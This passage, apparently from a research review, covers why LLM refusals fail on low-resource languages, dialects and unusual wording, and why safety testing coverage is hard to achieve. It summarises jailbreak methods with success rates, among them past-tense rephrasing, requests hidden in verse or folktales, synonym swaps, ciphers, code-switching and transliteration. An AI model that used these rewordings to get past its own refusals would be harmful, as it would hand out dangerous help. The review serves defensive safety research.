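In the six low-resource languages, models with the gate refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 54.5 points, compared with about 34 for the unmodified models. Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, were tested with the same data. CAST had a selectivity of 33.6, no better than the unmodified models. AdaSteer's was only 6.8 because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts.

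| Model | Unmodified | Gate without target-language examples | Gate with target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma improved without any target-language examples, which is good evidence that they already had usable information about harm. Llama got worse until the researchers recalibrated its threshold for each language.

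However, in 67.8% of Qwen's remaining failures, the gate had correctly classified the prompt as harmful and added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. In Amharic, this happened with 52.1% of all harmful prompts. Some of these responses may have been useless rather than harmful, because the judge counted garbled text as a failure to refuse.

An intervention that restores refusals doesn't by itself show that the model recognised harm, since the researcher may be supplying the missing signal. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, strengthened the English direction in every prompt without first classifying the prompt as harmful or harmless. Llama 3 8B then refused most harmful requests in four Nigerian languages, but it also refused at least 96% of harmless ones. Llama 3.1 70B refused nearly all the harmful requests, but Faruna didn't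 measure how many harmless ones it refused. A manual check found that most of the smaller models' apparent refusals were replies expressing uncertainty about the language.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The evidence that models recognise harm also depends on which harmless prompts researchers use. PolyRefuse contrasts harmful requests with ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects, so a classifier could separate the two by topic or style without detecting harm.

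Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with two sets of prompts. One paired harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones, much like PolyRefuse. The other came from XSTest, which contains harmful prompts and similarly worded harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. For each set, they trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to nine other languages. The table shows some of the AUC values for Qwen2.5 7B.

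| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The AUC fell by an average of 0.276 from the easy set to the hard set in the three low-resource languages, but by only 0.017 in the three high-resource ones. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. On the easy set, prompt length alone distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.688, which shows how much a classifier can gain from irrelevant cues.

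Balani and Panda's results support the claim that a boundary learned in English stops working in low-resource languages. They conclude more broadly that the representation of harm itself deteriorates, but they never trained a classifier on the other languages, so the information could still be present in a different direction. Translation could also be the cause. Overall translation quality doesn't explain the result, because it was similar for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese while their falls in AUC were very different. But a translation can score well overall and still lose the one distinction that makes a prompt harmless. Balani and Panda also mistakenly describe both halves of XSTest as safe, though the second half consists of unsafe prompts.

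Even without a change of language, this kind of classifier struggles to separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested five classifiers on 70 pairs of such requests. Their AUC fell from at least 0.996 on the original data to between 0.701 and 0.860. With their original thresholds, the classifiers caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues tested their gate on ordinary harmless instructions, so it could refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects much more often than its 12.7% rate suggests.

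### Recognition and refusal in different layers

Evidence from closely matched prompts also suggests that models can recognise harm without acting on it, at least in languages they know fairly well. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and translated the pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

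In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, where 1 is the same direction. But the signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the distance between the harmful and harmless means was 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English.

Refusal itself appeared later in the network. The activations of refused and answered requests differed most in the last layers, in a direction almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction in a single pass through the network, it had no lasting effect on the output. When they added it for every new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful answers.

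The link between recognition and refusal may depend on the language. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 subnetworks called experts. In the middle layers, the experts most associated with harm were often the same in English and the Indian languages, with an average overlap of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the last layer, the overlap was 0.03. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this drop as a cause of weaker refusals but didn't test it by changing which experts the model used.

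### Where the shared direction breaks down

Sarvam-30B's developers trained it for these Indian languages, so the results may not apply to languages that barely appear in a model's training data. Ivanova applied Wang and colleagues' method to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B, with English and Yoruba for comparison.

| Language | Silhouette | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
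| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Here the model did refuse less often as separation got worse. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one and affected refusals in most of the languages tested. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little effect, even in their own languages, after allowing for how rarely the model refused to begin with. Ivanova concludes that languages share a refusal direction to different degrees.

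The Bashkir and Tajik directions may be weak partly because the method uses only harmful prompts that the model already tends to refuse, and there may have been few of these in either language. Adding the English direction still considerably reduced the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so the model could refuse in all three languages.

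Measuring a single layer can also miss a signal. At the layer Ivanova used for the main comparison, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but the two were more similar several layers later. The translations may also be unreliable, because Ivanova was not fluent in Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik and checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less sharing in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of questions that models should decline, then wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers measured how much of the English signal remained in each language:

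retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Each r is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, not scaled to unit length. In the two-dimensional example, r is (3, 4) in English and (2, 1.5) in the low-resource language, so the retained share is 12/25, or 48%. The two vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the low-resource vector is half as long. In Sarvam-30B, the retained share would be roughly 53% to 60%.

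Oppong and colleagues reported retained shares for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For direct translations, the share was below 10% in every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. In six of the 12 combinations the share was negative, which means harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

The researchers suggest that the models understand the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal. They base this partly on the similarity between the vectors for the direct and localised prompts (cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996). This is weak evidence that the models recognised harm, because the researchers subtracted the same harmless mean from both sets, which could make the vectors similar even without recognition. In Amharic, heavy splitting into tokens and corrupted output could also have distorted the measurements. The researchers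 didn't change any activations, so the study can't show why the models failed to refuse.

### How far the accounts fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears if the cause of failure depends on the model's proficiency in the language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Minionese*. They compared 385 harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones in 18 languages and trained a separate classifier for each language, so their results don't depend on whether a boundary learned from English transfers to other languages.

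In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest of four resource tiers. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, the AUC was high even where the models answered many harmful requests, so they often failed to refuse although the harm was recognisable. In Yoruba and Zulu, both in the lowest tier, the AUC approached chance in the late layers, where the models seemed to lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

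A model's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests also depends on how subtle the difference is. In Yoruba, a model may distinguish an obvious request for a weapon from a recipe but fail to distinguish a harmful question about chemicals from a harmless one. The phrase "action failures, not representation failures" in the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper is therefore too general. They conclude more carefully that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

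Two findings still conflict. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in Amharic and Swahili scored clearly higher than harmless ones along a direction derived from high-resource languages. Oppong and colleagues found almost no such difference along the English direction in most cases, which means that direction can't separate the two groups well in those cases. The studies used different prompts and different directions, and either could explain the conflict. Running both sets of prompts through the same model, at several layers, would show which matters.

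All of this evidence comes from open models, mostly 2024 releases with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models such as Claude or GPT. Sarvam-30B and Llama 3.1 70B are larger but still much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The leading models handle many low-resource languages far better, so they may now fail to recognize harmful requests only when the language is rarer or the request is subtler, but none of these studies tests that.

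## Dialect, jargon, mixed languages and other unusual wording

English has far more training text than any other language, but regional dialects, slang, verse and specialist jargon are all rarer in that text than standard prose. A prompt written in English can therefore still be a rare input.

### The cost of writing in a dialect

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,200 questions about programming, logic, mathematics and planning. Each question was written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own regular grammar. The models answered with and without reasoning, and in all 16 comparisons they scored lower on the AAVE version, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The table shows some of the results with reasoning.

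| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |

The gap is small compared with the gaps between languages, but it appears in strong models too and is larger than the effect of careless typing. In a further test on smaller models, AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character errors and machine translation lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

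These comparisons assume that both versions of a question mean the same thing. Yang checked this with a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Sentences rewritten in AAVE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English all had a similarity above 0.98 to the originals, where 1 is the maximum. But those sentences came from a different collection, in which fixed rules had generated the dialect versions, so the check did not cover the reasoning questions. Yang also corrected the grammar of some of the original mathematics questions, so differences in clarity may explain part of the accuracy gap.

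### Where the dialect gap comes from

Yang looked for a gap between dialects at each stage of the model and found some difference at every stage, though it was not always a disadvantage.

The tokenizer contributes little to the accuracy gap. AAVE needed only 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English on average, and the Indian and Singaporean versions needed fewer tokens in total than the standard ones. Yang also tested nine models on questions split into single characters. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way the tokenizer splits a question isn't the main cause. The models had been trained with their usual tokenizers, so the experiment can't rule out an effect during training.

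The differences in what models learn in pretraining are larger. Nine base models were worse at predicting AAVE, typically giving the next token only about 57% of the probability they gave it in standard English (a difference of 0.56 in the natural logarithm). Yang also calculated the gradient for each question, which is the change that training on that text would make to the model's parameters. The gradients for the two versions of a question had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated questions in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English question had about the same effect as changing the dialect (0.36).

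Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from. The gradients are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a gradient reflects style as well as content, and two questions in standard English share a style. The gradients show that a model would learn something different if trained on the AAVE version, but not that it would learn less. Yang didn't train any models, so the study can't show when the accuracy gap arises.

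Reward models, which score responses during later training, had no consistent bias against AAVE. Eight of the ten that Yang tested scored the two versions of a question slightly differently, but they gave higher scores to standard English on programming problems and to AAVE on logic and planning. The evidence therefore suggests that the penalty comes mainly from pretraining, and the claim that every stage adds to it is too strong.

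### Why rewording can get past a refusal

Yang measured correct answers, not refusals. Refusals could depend even more on wording, because a model may have learned to refuse partly by recognising words and sentence forms typical of its safety data. Rewording a request can remove those cues without making the request harder to understand, which is another case of mismatched generalization.

A model may refuse a question that names an illegal drug but answer one that uses a local street name it has seen on a forum. Dense technical vocabulary can have the same effect. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) lists requests disguised as scientific language among the known failures of this kind. Slang and jargon also change who seems to be asking. A model may answer a question worded like a laboratory manual because it seems to come from a professional,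 rather than because the wording is rare.

### Requests in the past tense

One of the simplest rewordings changes only the tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a model turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests. When the requests were put in the past tense, it answered 57% on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0% to 53% within 20 attempts. Questions about the future worked less well: GPT-4o answered 61% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5%.

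The effect persisted in models from 2025. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 100 harmful requests written in the past tense, with one attempt each. The average attack success rate was 57%, and GPT-5's was 45%.

OpenAI (2025) also found the effect when it tested its own models and Anthropic's in a joint exercise. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust, but past-tense wording was their most common weakness. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often failed.

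The two studies disagree about o3, which had a success rate of 61% in Xu and colleagues' test. This may be because the studies judged responses differently. Xu and colleagues counted any response containing information that someone could plausibly misuse, and they warn that their rates don't show whether the answers would help in practice. OpenAI's staff read many of the responses and found that the automatic grader had often marked safe ones as failures. The effect is therefore real in 2025 models, but 57% probably overstates the practical risk. Neither study covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

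### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies. They wrote 20 poems by hand, each containing a harmful request, and the poems had an average attack success rate of 62%. For a larger test, they had another model convert 1,200 harmful prompts from a public benchmark into verse, so each poem had a prose version for comparison.

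| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The word "universal" in the title is too strong. Verse made a large difference for most companies' models but a small one for OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe responses to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). So the weakness is not inevitable, although the study can't show what the two companies did differently. Bisconti and colleagues describe their rates as a likely lower bound, but they note that judge models tend to label too many responses unsafe, which would make the rates too high.

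In some model families, larger models were less safe. GPT-5 nano gave unsafe responses to 1.5% of the converted poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and GPT-5 to 6.1%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to and so miss the harmful request, much as it might in a language it barely knows. But size made almost no difference among Google's three models, whose rates were all between 65% and 67%.

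### What verse changes

Verse differs from prose in its rhyme, metre and unusual word order, and it often replaces plain words with images. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which of these features weakens refusals. They studied one open model, Qwen3-14B, on which attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time in prose and 46.9% of the time in verse.

The researchers removed poetic devices from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added them to prose requests that the model had refused, using 30 pairs of prompts for each device. No single device made much difference. Changing one altered the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse five of the 30 poems, and adding it led the model to give unsafe answers to seven of the 30 prose requests.

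In those seven cases, however, the cause was word choice, not the rhyme itself. The researchers had replaced explicit harmful words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme. They tested the effect of vocabulary by adding the explicit terms from the prose to the poems and removing them from the prose. This changed the model's responses consistently, whereas swapping in fairly neutral terms did not.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that many small irregularities add up and that verse also avoids the words that trigger a refusal. Their evidence is stronger for the point about wording. If a model refuses a poem once the explicit words are restored, the form doesn't seem to give it much trouble. The model also recognised verse easily, since a simple classifier could use its internal attention patterns to tell poems from prose almost perfectly. The classifier was much worse at predicting which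 poems would get an unsafe answer. The sample was small, though, and other models may respond differently.

### Encoded text

Encoding a request hides every recognisable word, so it should be a strong test of whether refusals depend on vocabulary. Results vary widely between models. In the test by Xu and colleagues, requests in a cipher succeeded 49% of the time on average, but no more than 3% of the time with GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI also found only scattered failures on encoded text in the reasoning models it tested.

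Many responses counted as successful jailbreaks are only partly harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When partly harmful responses counted as successes, obfuscated requests succeeded 62.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for direct requests. Only 7.1% of the responses to obfuscated requests were fully harmful.

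### Mixed languages and changed scripts

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, and many type their language in Latin letters because their keyboard makes that easier. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) tested ten models with harmful requests that combined up to ten languages. These attacks succeeded 46.7% more often than standard attacks in English. Few people would mix ten languages in one question, so the result applies more to deliberate attacks than to everyday use.

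The most systematic comparison is the *Minionese* benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues. They took the 385 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts described earlier and changed their form in four ways, across 18 languages from four resource tiers. They then measured how often three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters failed to refuse the harmful version.

| Change of form | What it does | Failures to refuse |
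|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translates the whole request | More frequent in lower resource tiers |
| Translationese | Translates the request, translates it back into English, then translates it again | Similar, but often higher in the middle tiers |
| Transliteration | Translates the request and writes it in another script | 84% to 99% in several languages with non-Latin scripts, near zero in many with Latin scripts |
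| Code-switching | Translates only the words that make the request harmful | Moderate to high in every tier |

With plain translation, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the highest resource tier and nearly 80% in the lowest. In the lowest tier, the rate was about 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and 35% for Aya Expanse 8B. The effect of transliteration depended on a language's script instead of its resource tier. Transliteration was most effective in well-resourced languages normally written in non-Latin scripts, where the models refused most ordinary translations. A safety test that covers a language only in its official script can therefore miss the way many people type it.

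The pattern for code-switching may arise because refusals depend on recognising explicit English words. The benchmark translates only the words that differ between the harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart, so it removes those cues while leaving the rest of the sentence in English. Ifebi and colleagues instead suggest that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language. They didn't test this by changing activations, and their reported internal measurements are for ordinary translations.

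Some of the transliteration results look unreliable. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters can do little except remove accents and dots, yet Qwen's failure rate in Yoruba fell from 75% to 0%. The paper also puts this 0% at 38 points below the English rate, which implies an English rate of 38%. It puts the Russian rate 48 points below the English one, which would make the Russian rate negative.

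The benchmark also counts every response that isn't a refusal as a success for the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored the same attacks with several methods, using 50 requests in low-resource languages on each of three models. The success rate was 96.0% by a method that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% by the strictest method. One model often just translated the request back into English. Ifebi and colleagues removed responses that were very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent English translation of the request would pass that filter. Their results are therefore better evidence of how refusals vary with each change of form than of how often each change leads to harm.

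### Is rarity the cause?

The web is full of text about the past, so failures involving the past tense can't be explained simply by wording that was rare in training, as all these failures often are. Hypothetical questions are also ordinary English, yet in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, hypothetical framing had a success rate of 53.4%, not far below the 62.3% for obfuscated text.

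A change in apparent purpose explains these cases better. A question about how people once did something sounds like a question about history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI's o1 models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a request might be harmful, then answered because it was about the past. Answering is sometimes defensible, because the rewording changes what the user is asking for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a harmful question about promoting racism became a question about how people had promoted it in the past, and Claude answered with the kind of material found in a history textbook.

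Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked a second copy of each model to screen requests for harmful intent. The screening model let through 75% of past-tense requests but only 16% of those in a cipher and 2% of those hidden in computer code. In one case, GPT-5 passed a past-tense request because it seemed to show an academic interest. The models were more likely to flag strange text than ordinary text, which is the opposite of what rarity alone would predict. But screening differs from answering, and a model told to look for bad intent may treat oddness as a warning sign that it would otherwise ignore.

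The framing of a harmful request also has a large effect when the language stays the same. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) added persuasive arguments to harmful requests in Indian languages, which raised attack success by 31.6 points on average for Gemma 3 4B and by 39.1 points for Qwen3 8B.

Rarity could still matter, because the past tense, though common in pretraining, may be rare among the harmful requests in safety data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that this data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, which would also explain why the future tense worked less well. Their other explanation is that models treat questions about the past as more innocent. Outsiders can't tell which is right without access to developers' safety data.

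Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. The share of new past-tense requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 74% to 24% or lower. With enough training examples it reached zero, but the model then refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. The training could have worked by filling a gap in the data or by teaching the model that a historical framing doesn't make a harmful request acceptable, and these results don't distinguish between the two.

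Research on the model's internals suggests that tense itself plays a role. *ASGuard* (2025) linked the past-tense failure in Llama 3.1 8B to specific attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Some of these heads also distinguish past from present tense, which fits an effect of framing but doesn't rule out a gap in the safety data. Different rewordings may also work in different ways. According to *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), an analysis of 10,800 jailbreak attempts found that 35 attack methods relied on distinct internal features.

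Verse probably combines both causes. Its form is unusual, and it also hides explicit words and makes a request look like literature. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up by the same research group, placed harmful requests in folktales, which are a familiar kind of prose. The attacks succeeded 94% of the time on two of the models tested. The group attributes the poems' success mainly to mismatched generalization and the tales' success mainly to competing objectives, but thinks both mechanisms probably operate in each case. It suggests that the tales add fictional framing to the change of style that the poems also use.

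### How to separate rarity from framing

Researchers could write each harmful request in four versions, changing the wording and the apparent purpose independently:

| | Purpose plainly harmful | Purpose apparently innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Common wording | Direct request | Question about history |
| Rare wording | Direct request in dialect or another script | Request in a poem or story |

Refusals should fall from the top row to the bottom if rarity is the cause, and from the left column to the right if framing is. The researchers could measure rarity by the probability the model assigns to the wording, and have people rate the apparent purpose without seeing the model's responses. They would also need harmless requests in all four versions, and a test of whether the model understood each one.

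Translation and dialect are the most useful cases for separating the effect of rarity from that of framing, because they can change a request's wording while leaving its purpose plain. The rise in failures from high-resource to low-resource languages is therefore better evidence for the effect of rarity than any result on tense or verse. The questions Yang used could serve as a model for a test in English. If models refused plainly harmful requests less often in AAVE than in standard English, framing would be an unlikely explanation.

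A training experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could take an open model with public safety data and change one ordinary feature of the harmful examples, for instance by rewriting every polite question as a command. This would make a common phrasing rare in the safety data without changing the apparent intent of the requests. They would then retrain the model and test it on harmful requests phrased as polite questions. If it answered more of them than a copy trained on the original data, that would show that a gap in the safety data is enough to cause the failure.

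## Why rare inputs are hard to cover

If gaps in training data cause many of these failures, developers could address them by filling the gaps. They would need enough text in each language for a model to understand it, safety examples that teach the model what to refuse, and tests that show whether the training worked. They have almost none of this for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

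### How little text there is

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thorough public attempts to collect web text in every language except English. The team started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, removed duplicates and poor-quality pages, and sorted the remaining 5 billion documents by language and script. They found text in 1,868 language-script pairs, but very little in most of them.

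| Documents found | Combinations of language and script |
|---|---|
| Any | 1,868 |
| More than 100 | 1,226 |
| More than 1,000 | 474 |
| At least 10,000 | 203 |

The corpus counts some languages more than once because they appear in more than one script, so it covers fewer than 1,868 languages and misses more than 5,000. A few of the missing languages may have text online that the researchers' language detector failed to recognise. The detector has about 1,880 labels, and pages in any other language are dropped or mislabelled.

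The small collections also draw on very few sources. In 70% of the combinations, more than half the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Often little else exists online. The detector may add to the imbalance. In many languages its training text came only from the Bible, so it probably recognises scripture more easily than a conversation about football. A model can learn some grammar from such text, but the text contains few words for bank fraud or vaccines.

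Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, found that together they account for less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2. Russian alone accounts for 13.3%. The researchers tried to assess which African languages were ready to include in AI safety tests, but could rank only 58. They put nearly all the others directly in the lowest category because a standard set of translated test sentences doesn't include them.

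Azime and colleagues rated 15 of the 58 languages "fully ready". They ranked languages by the amount of web text, the quality of machine translation, the number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy, but they didn't measure whether models are safe in these languages.

### Wrong labels and machine translation

A dataset can contain far less usable text in a language than it lists. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check samples of about 100 lines from 205 collections, each covering one language in one of five major public datasets. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences, and in 87, less than half the text was acceptable. Some lines were in the wrong language, some were not language at all, and many paired translations didn't match. The researchers deliberately included the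 smallest collections, so the results describe the rare languages better than the datasets as a whole.

Wrong labels affect rare languages most because even an accurate detector can mislabel more pages from a large language than the rare language has in total. Suppose a crawl contains a million pages in a large language and 100 in a small related one. The detector correctly labels 95 of the 100, but it also gives the small language's label to 0.1% of the million, which is 1,000 pages. Of the 1,095 pages labeled as the small language, 91% are actually in the large one.

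Penedo and colleagues report that contamination sometimes exceeds 90%. They removed many of the false matches by checking for words that are common in the small language but uncommon elsewhere. But strict cleaning also discards scarce data. In their Swahili experiments, the most successful detector setting removed almost 65% of the pages.

Labels seem to be more accurate in newer datasets. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), another large web corpus, fluent speakers inspected an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages and found few in the wrong language. The exceptions involved closely related languages. The Bosnian collection was mostly Serbian, and the Asturian one often contained Spanish. Quality was harder to judge, and one Czech annotator marked 34% of the text as unnatural while another marked 1%. The project could check only languages for which it had annotators, so its results are weak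 evidence about the rarest ones.

Text in the right language may still be a poor machine translation. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) matched 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. On average, a translated sentence in one of the ten languages with the most data existed in four languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Translation quality fell as the number of languages rose, which suggests that machines had produced most of the widely translated text. Much of it seemed to come from low-quality English articles, such as tips for new boat owners, that websites had probably translated in bulk for advertising money.

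The study's best-known figure, 57.1%, is the share of translated sentences that exist in three or more languages, not the share of the web that machines have translated. The study also covers only web crawls that ended in early 2020 and 90 languages that translation software tended to support. Languages without such software probably have less machine-translated text because nobody could produce it cheaply, but they will lose that protection as the software adds them.

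Newer estimates are uncertain for the same languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tracks AI-written and AI-edited pages in Common Crawl up to August 2026. Its figures are less reliable outside English, because the researchers calibrated their method on text from 2023 models in only some of the languages.

### What translated safety data misses

Safety training also needs examples of harmful requests as speakers of a language would write them. Translating English examples is the cheapest way to get them. According to the August 2026 systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, researchers still build most of their datasets this way.

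A translated dataset covers only the harms its English authors thought of. The review describes a Hausa case in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English would not have caught this, because its authors would have had no reason to ask about those products. Slang causes similar gaps, since an everyday word in one city may be the name of a drug in another.

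Laws vary even between countries that share a language. Gambling, abortion or insulting a monarch may be legal in one country and a crime in another. Somebody has to decide how the model should handle questions about them in each country, and a translator working from an English answer has no basis for that decision.

Azime and colleagues add that developers often start by machine-translating safety data. A poor translation makes both the training examples and the tests poor, so a model's problems in that language can go unnoticed.

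Native speakers can fix much of this, but they also have to recognise local harms, read disturbing material and apply the same standard as each other. The two Czech annotators did not apply the same standard even to a simpler question. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) found that tests for low-resource languages often depend on outside funding and several cooperating institutions. Tests written by native speakers are most extensive where institutions have invested in them, as in Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali. A language with far fewer speakers than Bengali, which has about 230 million, is unlikely to attract the same investment.

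### Which languages researchers study

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, 118 papers studied only English and 35 studied other languages. Even Chinese, which has plenty of text and many researchers, received only about a tenth as much attention as English. The survey also found reports of multilingual safety work for only five of the 20 multilingual models it examined. Other developers may have done such work without publishing it, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

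The systematic review shows that little of this research covers the rarest languages. It kept 50 studies from about 1,500 records and lists only three benchmarks on safety or truthfulness for African languages. The search covered work in English in large academic databases, so it may have missed local publications.

Mustafa and Wu found that seven of 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of ten ability benchmarks. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because they included the ability benchmarks partly as examples of good method. But those benchmarks show that researchers can collect native-written data in these languages. Of all 37 benchmarks, only eight consisted entirely of native-written material, and only two covered speech, which many people use where typing is impractical. The benchmarks largely omitted Central Asian languages, Indigenous languages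 of the Americas and the languages of much of sub-Saharan Africa.

### How many tests full coverage would take

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of harmful requests of some kind in some language. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when p is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

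The developer therefore needs 299 tests without a failure. A plan that allows for one failure needs 473.

Requests also differ by type of harm, and a model that refuses to help with fraud may still give dangerous medical advice. XSafety, the multilingual test from *All Languages Matter* (2023), distinguishes 14 categories. Testing each one separately in every language would take

7,000 × 14 × 299 ≈ 29.3 million tests

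and the developer would have to repeat them for each new model. XSafety itself has 28,000 examples in ten languages, or 200 for each combination of language and category. A model that passed all 200 would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 1.5%.

Computers could run 29 million tests, since Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses for a single study. Checking the responses by hand would be harder. At one minute per response, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 244 years. Automatic judges would be faster, but researchers know least about their accuracy in the rarest languages.

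The calculation also generously assumes that the judge is perfect and that the requests are a fair sample of what people would ask. Testing 299 near-copies of one question would show little more than testing it once. Any list of requests is also likely to be incomplete. If many kinds of request appear only once in a sample, many others have probably not appeared at all, by the same reasoning as the Good-Turing estimate.

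Even a fairly safe model would have difficulty passing every test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, it would pass all 299 tests only 22% of the time. But if the failure rate were exactly 1% in all 98,000 combinations of language and category, about 4,900 of them would pass by luck.
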